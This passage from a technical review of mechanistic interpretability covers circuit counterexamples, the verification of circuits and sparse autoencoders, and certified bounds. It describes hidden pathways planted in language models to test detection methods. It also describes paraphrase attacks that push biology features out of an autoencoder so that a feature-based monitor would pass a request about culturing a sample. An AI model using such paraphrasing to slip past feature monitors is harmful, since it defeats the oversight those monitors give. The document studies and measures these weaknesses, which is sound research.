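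An unnatural state can be harmless. If later layers multiply the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so $v$ has no effect. An unnatural state is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues add that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being tested.

Distance from natural activations is a poor way to tell these cases apart. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This is the distance from the average activation, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies. It then labels the deviation harmful if the patch changes the result by at least 10% of the original difference. But the average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural data equals the number of dimensions,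 so an ordinary activation with 768 dimensions has a distance of about 28, far above the threshold. A counterexample also has a large effect by definition, so a tester who followed these rules would dismiss nearly every one as an artefact.

Liu and Chen tested such distances on four language models to which they had added hidden pathways. They designed the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt but activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures identified interventions that gave the expected answer through a hidden pathway with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5.

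Their alternative restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of their values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

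To adapt the method to counterexamples, a tester can restrict later neurons in the same way and check whether the circuit still disagrees with the model. For IOI, the tester would take the ranges from all prompts in the scope, because GPT-2 small rarely repeats the giver's name and there are few ordinary examples of that answer. If the disagreement disappears, an unnatural state probably caused it, but if it remains, an unusual combination of neuron activations could still be the cause.

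In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neuron activations outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but each intervention changed the model in only one place, whereas a circuit test replaces thousands of connections at once.

### Missing components and missing connections

If the disagreement survives other ablations, the circuit is probably missing something. The tester can find out what kind of thing by running both tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared. The edge-level test keeps only the circuit's own connections, while the more lenient source-level test keeps all outgoing connections of the circuit's components.

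For example, the connections shared by all their copying circuits achieved 12–62% accuracy in the edge-level test, depending on the model, and 51–99% in the source-level test.

A source-level pass is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, but when an input fails, comparing the source-level and edge-level tests can help show what the circuit is missing. If the disagreement appears only in the edge-level test, the circuit has the right components but lacks some of their connections. If it appears in both tests, the circuit is probably missing at least one component.

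The tester can then restore omitted parts one at a time, letting each carry its clean value again, and record how much of the disagreement disappears. There are several complications:

- Two parts may work only together, so that restoring either alone does nothing. The tester should also try groups, starting with the parts that help most.
- The disagreement can grow before it shrinks. For one of Wu and colleagues' prompts, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.
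- Any addition may help a little, so the tester needs random additions of the same size for comparison. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, random connections raised accuracy by 1–3 percentage points, compared with 12–76 for connections that the extraction method had selected.
- Rounding can swamp small effects. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard calculation gave wrong scores for 341 of the 739 connections in the published IOI circuit, where "wrong" means negative or off by more than 10%. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections in the model were still the same, so this matters only for small changes. Higher numerical precision removes the problem.

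### One IOI failure from disagreement to verdict

In one of the worst matched IOI pairs, Alicia and Steven are at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss. The model answers "Alicia" and the circuit answers "Steven", with a KL divergence of 6.62. The published outputs are enough for the first four checks:

1. **Scope.** The prompt follows the original template, and the corrupted input has the same place and object. The pair is in scope.
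2. **Intact model.** The model gives the right answer. "Alicia" has a logit of 18.22, and "Steven" is outside the top three, so its logit is at most 15.10. The logit difference is at least 3.1, which is not unusually small for this task.
3. **Score.** KL divergence has no denominator. The logit difference shows the same failure, because the circuit prefers "Steven" by at least 5.5. The gap between model and circuit is at least 8.6.
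4. **Noise.** This is one pair, so there is no sampling error, and the gap is far too large to come from rounding.

The ablation and the circuit still need to be checked. Two more steps would do this and also test whether romantic objects activate components outside the circuit.

The tester would first keep the prompt and replace the corrupted input with perhaps 20 others that have the same place and object but different names. If the circuit outputs "Alicia" with nearly all of them, the original corrupted input was unusual. If it keeps outputting "Steven", the fault is more likely in the circuit.

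The tester would then restore the missing connections. Doing this for one head or MLP at a time takes at most 156 runs per corrupted input. Restoring connections individually is slower but feasible. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 31,752 are outside the circuit, so 20 corrupted inputs would need about 635,000 runs, fewer than the million in the original test.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The failure disappears with most other corrupted inputs | The claim about every corrupted input is false, but the account of how the model selects a name may be right |
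| One or a few restored parts close the gap, on this prompt and on new ones | The circuit is incomplete and worth amending |
| The gap closes only after hundreds of restorations | The account misses much of what the model does |
| Different prompts need different parts | The model may use more than one mechanism |

If the romantic-object explanation is right, the restored parts should help on prompts about kisses and do little on the same prompts about drinks.

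### Amending a mechanism or dropping it

A counterexample may refute only part of an account. On the prompts that repeated Mary's name, the original heads were still enough, but the published connections and algorithm were not. The account still identifies which heads matter, but anyone who relies on its algorithm to predict the model's answers needs a new account.

Amending the circuit makes sense if the addition is small, has a role the researcher can describe, and improves agreement with the full model on prompts that weren't used to find it. The last condition matters because a researcher can remove any counterexample by adding parts until the circuit matches the full model. Ablating the original parts of the amended circuit is also useful. If the circuit works just as well without them, the original account was wrong and the added parts produce the behavior on their own.

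A larger circuit can also make a model's two mechanisms look like one. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Yet a circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one extracted from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in only one of the two single-task circuits. This merging does not always happen, since two of the nine mixtures did not show it with a cruder extraction method.

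The tester can check whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms by extracting a circuit from each and trying it on the other. Comparing the circuits' connections alone is unreliable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different connections for common and rare words, but the connections that seemed specific to one group helped the other groups 81–97% as much as their own. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three of their five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits.

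They also checked that their test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from memory, depending on the first token, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This weakens Wu and colleagues' conclusion that different sentence templates activate different circuits and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Most of their evidence is that the circuits share few connections, but the copying experiments show that this is compatible with a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are better evidence and support a more moderate view. Transfer failing in both directions is the clearest sign of separate mechanisms, and this happened in only 7 of the 136 pairs. In the 86 pairs with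 one-way transfer, one circuit may cover more than the other, so the researcher should try the broader circuit before splitting the claim.

### Narrowing the scope after a failure

Instead of changing the mechanism, a researcher can exclude the inputs on which it failed. Sometimes this is right, because the original scope was a guess about which inputs the model treats alike. But if $S$ is the original scope, $d$ the disagreement and $\tau$ the tolerance, repeated exclusions lead towards

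$$S' = \{x \in S : d(M(x), H(x)) \le \tau\}.$$

The claim is true on $S'$ by definition, whatever the mechanism $H$ says, so no input can refute it.

Two recent proposals come close to this. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues would likewise define a circuit's scope by the model's computation rather than by a human-chosen task label. Both ideas could produce more accurate explanations, but they need a way to decide whether an input is in scope without first checking whether the circuit works on it.

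Rai and colleagues tried to do this by grouping prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each. The method separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, they looked at the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in both directions. The circuits extracted from the groups clearly divided the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. They also say that assigning new prompts to groups remains an open problem. For now, it is safer to define a scope by describing the text.

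Suppose a defender of the IOI circuit excludes romantic objects from the claim. Kisses, necklaces and rings are three of the eight objects in the test, so the claim would no longer cover 37.5% of the prompts. It would still have counterexamples, because two of the ten worst matched pairs involve basketballs. Excluding basketballs too would remove another eighth of the prompts, and there is no obvious reason why the model should treat a basketball like a kiss.

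A researcher who narrows a claim's scope should state the exclusion as a property of the text, give a reason for it, and report how much of the original scope remains. They should then search the narrower scope again with new prompts. They should also test the circuit on the excluded prompts. If it does as well on most of them as on the prompts still in scope, the exclusion removed the failures without identifying their cause.

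## Proving that no counterexample exists, and retraining when one does

A proof can rule out counterexamples that a search might miss, but only for a precisely stated set of inputs. Let $\delta^*$ be the largest disagreement between the mechanism and the model anywhere in the set. An attack gives a lower limit, $\underline{\delta}$, which is the worst case it found. A formal verifier, a program that reasons about the whole set at once, gives an upper limit, $\overline{\delta}$, known as a certified bound. The truth lies between them:

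$$\underline{\delta} \le \delta^* \le \overline{\delta}.$$

Suppose an attack finds a disagreement of 0.3 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 0.7. A claim with a tolerance of 0.8 is true for the whole set, and a claim with a tolerance of 0.2 is false. A claim with a tolerance of 0.5 is undecided until a stronger attack or a tighter proof settles it, because a verifier's failure to prove a claim is not a counterexample.

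### Joining a circuit to the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two properties that a verifier can check. A circuit is input-robust if it stays close to the model throughout a small neighbourhood of each of several chosen inputs $x_j$, while the parts outside the circuit keep constant values $\alpha$:

$$|f_G(z) - f_C(z \mid \alpha)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

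Here $f_G$ is the model's logit for the correct class and $f_C$ is the circuit's. The second condition lets each pixel change by up to $\epsilon$.

A circuit is patching-robust if, with its input fixed at $x_j$, it stays close to the model whichever single input in the neighbourhood supplies the values of all the ablated parts.

Verifiers normally check one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network that outputs the logits of both. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the circuit receives a fixed input while the model receives a varying one and supplies its activations to the ablated parts of the circuit.

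A small example shows why joining them helps. Suppose a model has one input $x$ and two neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$, and outputs $2h_1 + h_2$. The circuit keeps $h_1$ and sets $h_2$ to zero, so it outputs $2h_1$. If $x$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
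| Model's output | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Circuit's output | 1.8 | 2.2 |

If the verifier treats the two outputs as unrelated, their difference could range from 1.9 − 2.2 = −0.3 to 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, and the certified bound is 0.7. But both halves of the joined network take the same input $x$, so a verifier that tracks this can cancel $2h_1$. Only $h_2$ remains, and the bound falls to 0.3, which is the true maximum.

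With a tolerance of 0.5, the second calculation proves the claim and the first does not. If $x$ can range from 0.6 to 1.4 instead, $h_2$ reaches 0.6 and the claim is false. A test at $x = 1$ would miss the violation because the difference there is only 0.2.

The wider range also makes the proof harder because $h_2$ is off for some values of $x$ and on for others. An exact verifier has to check both cases, and each such neuron can double the number of cases. Most verifiers therefore use looser bounds for some neurons and stop without a result if they reach a time limit.

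### Ordinary and certified circuits in image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in four small vision networks. They started with the whole network and tried to remove one component at a time. The ordinary method removed a component if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on a few sample images, usually three from one class. The certified method removed it only if the verifier could prove the same for the whole neighbourhood of each image. They then ran the verifier on the ordinary circuits too. All figures except the number of components are averages over about 100 circuits:

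| Task | Components in network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that held throughout | Certified circuit: size | Time, ordinary | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
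| TaxiNet (guiding a taxiing aircraft) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Every certified circuit held throughout its neighbourhood, but this was guaranteed because the method keeps only circuits with a proof. The guarantee required only one to three extra components on average, which is a more informative result. The TaxiNet result is less impressive because a circuit with 6.8 of the network's 8 filters leaves out too little to explain much.

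The ordinary circuits failed under very small changes to the input; on CIFAR-10, the altered images look almost identical to the originals. The failure rate depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. On MNIST, 46% of the ordinary circuits held when each pixel could change by 0.005, 19.2% at 0.01 and none at 0.05. To hold at 0.05, the certified circuits needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is most of the network.

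The share of circuits that hold also depends on the score. For the MNIST figures in the table, the logit of the right class could differ by up to 2. When the right class instead had to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits held, so many of the failures under the first score would not have changed the answer.

Each of these proofs also covers only the neighbourhoods of a few images, not everything the network would classify as a 7 or a stop sign. Even so, the MNIST proofs took about 2,000 times as long as the ordinary search. The network they covered has about 10,500 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

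### What the ablated parts still carry

Circuits found with zero or mean ablation also did badly on patching robustness, with 33% to 63% passing. The certified circuits were about the same size, and smaller on MNIST (17 neurons instead of 19 or 20).

The stricter test probably allows a smaller circuit because the substituted values come from images nearly identical to the original, so the ablated parts still carry most of their usual information. If the neighbourhood shrank to a single point, every ablated part would have its normal value and even an empty circuit would pass. Similarly, one search by Hadad and colleagues that required both kinds of robustness returned an empty circuit, which they left out of the results.

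Patching robustness in a small neighbourhood is a much weaker claim than agreement under resample ablation, which substitutes values from a prompt with different names or a different year. On MNIST, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons as the neighbourhood's radius rose from 0.005 to 0.05.

Requiring both properties helps when repairing a circuit, because adding a component can make a circuit worse. For example, if a network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, a circuit that keeps only the last term is exact, but adding just one of the other two terms breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen to a circuit with both properties if the neighbourhood for ablated values contains the one for inputs, and if any mixture of activations from two inputs is one that a single input could produce. Real networks often violate the second condition, which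 is also why resample ablation creates unnatural states.

### Proofs about transformers

Before anyone certified circuits, researchers tried to use explanations to prove facts about the model itself. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) sought to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers without MLPs that output the largest of several numbers. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets the proof skip much of that work without weakening the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use such a proof to score the explanation, with a tight bound indicating that the explanation is accurate and a short proof indicating that it is simple.

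The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", in the paper's terminology. An explanation always leaves something out, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. If 100 parts of a model each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, even though independent errors with random signs would typically add up to only about 0.1.

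*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models. Two other 2026 papers handle models the size of GPT-2, one by proving something narrower and the other by changing the model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the token an attention head attends to most provably stays the same when the input changes slightly. The tests used 60 IOI prompts and two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, which the IOI account describes as detecting duplicated names. When each number in the token vectors could change by up to 0.0005, head 0.10 provably kept the same most-attended token on all 60 prompts, but head 0.1 did so on only one. With changes of up to 0.002, neither head passed reliably.

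These neighbourhoods cover changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proof doesn't cover changing a word. Head 0.1 was also the weaker of the two on unaltered prompts, where it showed the expected pattern on 36 of 60. The proofs for the first layer are complete, but those for deeper layers rely on an error estimate from sampled points, multiplied by a safety factor. Attacks on 150 inputs at three radii found no violation, which is good evidence for the estimate but doesn't prove it.

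*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves much more about a circuit, but only after rebuilding the model. The circuit's task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with simpler attention and MLP functions, removed its normalisation layers, and replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs. A solver took about 67 seconds to confirm that the resulting three-connection circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary for some of them.

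For a fixed list, running every prompt would establish the same agreement. The solver adds a guarantee for small changes to the final residual stream, where the model is linear. Suppose the right token leads a competitor by a margin $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the vectors that produce their logits. If no number in the stream changes by more than $\epsilon$, the right token stays ahead whenever

$$m > \epsilon\, \|u_y - u_t\|_1.$$

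Every prompt could tolerate changes of up to 0.015. Somani states that these results apply only to the rebuilt model on the listed prompts, and includes a counterexample from outside the list to show that they don't extend to all prompts.

In the same work, small natural circuits for a similar bracket task were repeatedly almost exact on new prompts but never fully exact. The only exact circuit included all 144 attention heads.

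### Paraphrase attacks on replacement networks

Replacement networks are easier to verify than whole models because each has only one wide hidden layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) attacked and verified SAEs and transcoders from five model families. They looked at paraphrases, whereas Li and colleagues inserted arbitrary tokens.

They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word with many meanings in each, and changed only the words before it. There were three levels of change:

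- **Minor:** replace one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.
- **Medium:** replace every content word before the target with a synonym.
- **Major:** have a language model rephrase the sentence but keep the target word.

For each sentence, they recorded the model's activations at the target word in every paraphrase and drew a box around them, using the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. They then used projected gradient search to find the point in the box whose 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence. They compared the two lists of features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 10 of their 20 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

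The table shows the average over all layers, with the worst layer in brackets:

| Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
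| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight both come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable network in the table. For the Gemma 2 SAE, an average of 0.78 means that 17 or 18 of the 20 features remained after a minor attack. Neither SAEs nor transcoders are consistently more stable.

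The attacked points may also not correspond to any paraphrase. If one paraphrase raises the first coordinate and another raises the second, the box includes points where both are high, even though there may be no sentence that produces that combination. With hundreds of coordinates, most of the box could consist of such points. The figures show how much the features can change within the box, and real paraphrases may change them less.

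This also applies to the paper's main example, a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. The permitted changes are synonym swaps such as "somebody" for "someone". The attack pushed all four biology features out of the eight strongest, so a monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through. But the search chose the activations from inside the box, so it is unclear whether any real rewording has this effect.

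### Certified bounds for each layer

A stable list of features is worth little if the replacement network doesn't match the model. An SAE that always reported the same features would have a perfect Jaccard index. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the largest error in any coordinate, over the whole box $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty,$$

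where TC is the transcoder. The verifier works on the difference as a single network, much as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits.

The calculation is cheap because the hidden features depend linearly on the activations until the last step. If the box has centre $c$ and extends $r_j$ to either side in coordinate $j$, feature $i$ has a value before its activation function between

$$w_i \cdot c + b_i - \sum_j r_j |w_{ij}| \quad \text{and} \quad w_i \cdot c + b_i + \sum_j r_j |w_{ij}|.$$

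The verifier approximates the activation function over this range with a straight line and a margin of error. Everything else is linear, so it can combine the encoder, the slopes and the decoder into one matrix. For GPT-2, that matrix is 768 by 768, so the verifier doesn't have to track a set in the SAE's 24,576 dimensions. Verifying a typical sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop. To find the smallest provable bound, the method halves its guess after each successful proof and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the gap between the failed and proven guesses.

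In layer 1 of GPT-2, the SAE's certified error was typically below 1, about as large as the differences that adversarial inputs caused in the model's own residual stream. The certified error grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features allow meaningful interpretation. The attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, as expected, since an SAE only has to copy its input.

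For the Llama SAE at layer 1, the median bounds were:

| Level of change | Largest error found by attack | Certified bound | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the SAE provably passes for nearly three-quarters of sentences under minor changes. Under medium and major changes, the result is typically undecided. The bounds are far apart partly because this SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features, so whether one feature is active depends on all the others. Under major changes, the verifier can't determine for almost any of the SAE's 131,072 features whether it will be among those 32.

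### Retraining a replacement network

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 on 600 sentences. In adversarial training, they added points found by gradient search to the training data. In verification-aware training, they penalised the size of the region that the verifier could not rule out:

$$L = (1 - \tau)\, L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \tau\, L_{\text{volume}},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Verification-aware training cut the certified bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered text from 74 to 14, although nothing in the new loss rewards sparsity.

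A 90% cut can still leave a large bound. In one set of runs, the median bound after retraining was about 50, while in the typical box no coordinate moved by more than about 0.7. The guarantee therefore allows an error many times larger than the change in the activations that the SAE is supposed to describe. The true error may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that.

Retraining also made the bound worse for very small changes. In a separate experiment, Ladner and Althoff used boxes with the same radius in every coordinate and retrained the SAE for each radius:

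| Radius | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

At the smallest radius, both methods nearly tripled the median bound, probably because the retrained SAEs reconstruct even unaltered text less accurately. The original SAE may be better for someone who only needs to describe ordinary sentences. At the largest radius, none of the bounds is small enough to be useful.

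The feature lists improved much less than the errors. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 features passed this test. If $s$ of the 20 features stay, the Jaccard index is at least $s/(40 - s)$, so the guaranteed overlap is only about 0.05 to 0.08.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the model. Its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases, so its activations may well change enough to justify different features. That explanation is plausible, but the survival test is also cautious, and many features that fail it may still survive in practice. A list of 20 features is also too long for an SAE with an average of 14 active features, because inactive features fill the remaining places.

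A retrained SAE may also need new labels. Retraining changes the weights that determine when a feature fires, so a label written for the original feature may no longer be accurate.

### Why nobody can yet prove this for a whole language model

The bounds for each layer start from activations that the model produced on sampled paraphrases. A proof about text would have to start with every permitted sentence and follow the whole set through the model. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies uncertain quantities, and every approximation widens the set. If the set doubled in width at each of GPT-2's 12 blocks, it would end up 4,096 times as wide as it began.

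Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block at a time. Each block would have an input box, and the verifier would have to show that every output of one block lies inside the next block's box. If this worked for every pair of neighbouring blocks, the separate proofs would combine into one for the whole model. At present the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6, and the experiment with different radii shows that enlarging them makes the error bounds worse.

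Another option is to retrain the model's blocks to amplify small changes less. Somani's work suggests that designing a model for verification can work when verifying an existing one fails. But the proof then applies to the new model, so it doesn't help explain the old one.

Retraining a model may also make its circuits simpler. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an adversarially trained language model and a normally trained one. To reach 90% faithfulness, the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 connections and the normally trained model needed 4,000. At 95%, they needed 2,000 and 16,000. The models tied at 80–85%, and the normally trained model needed fewer connections at 70%. These faithfulness scores are average-case, so it is still unknown whether the smaller circuits have fewer counterexamples.

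### A stable circuit can still be wrong

*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same when someone edits the dataset used to find it. Despite the name, the guarantee does not cover whether the circuit agrees with the model on every input.

It works with any circuit-finding algorithm. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if it can show, with 99.9% confidence, that the algorithm would select that component in more than a share $t$ of such runs. The decision then provably stays the same after up to

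$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. With $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.95$, the settings for the main image experiments, $r$ is 1. Deleting more examples in each run gives a stronger guarantee, but leaves the algorithm less data to work with.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections for IOI and 75% fewer for greater-than. This stability reduces arbitrary differences between circuits, but it doesn't guarantee that a circuit is correct, because a stable algorithm could return the same wrong circuit every time.

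One of the image results shows how far stability and faithfulness can differ. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But the circuits and the full model must disagree on at least 87% of these images, which counts against any claim that the circuits reproduce the model. Each circuit was also built to recognise one class and tested only on images of that class, which makes high accuracy easier.

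### Worst-case scores in circuit discovery

Hadad and colleagues built a worst-case test into circuit discovery, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suggested, but only for small image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a method that does this for ordinary language models, and the usual benchmark doesn't encourage developing one. In the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), each test input comes with one fixed corrupted input, so the evaluation doesn't search for the worst pairing.

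The closest attempt may be the IOI case study by Zhang, Geng and Zhang. They looked for attention heads to restore to the published circuit so that it would reproduce GPT-2's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Restoring selected heads substantially improved the match on errors and mostly preserved the correct answers. This method repairs a circuit using known failures, but it improves the rate of agreement over a set of errors rather than searching for the largest disagreement.

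A researcher could build a worst-case method from existing parts:

1. Extract a circuit in the usual way.
2. Search for the prompts and corrupted inputs on which it disagrees most with the model.
3. Add these pairs to the discovery data, with enough weight that the average can't hide them.
4. Extract the circuit again, and repeat until new searches find nothing above the tolerance.
5. Test the final circuit with a different search method and new prompts.

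The last step matters because retraining can make a circuit robust to only one kind of attack. The procedure would not prove that no counterexample exists, but it would need much less computation than formal verification and could run on language models now.

The circuit may also keep growing. Somani's exact bracket circuit needed every attention head, and Hadad and colleagues' certified MNIST circuits grew to include most of the network as the neighbourhood widened. Researchers should therefore plot circuit size against the worst disagreement found to see whether any small circuit meets the tolerance.
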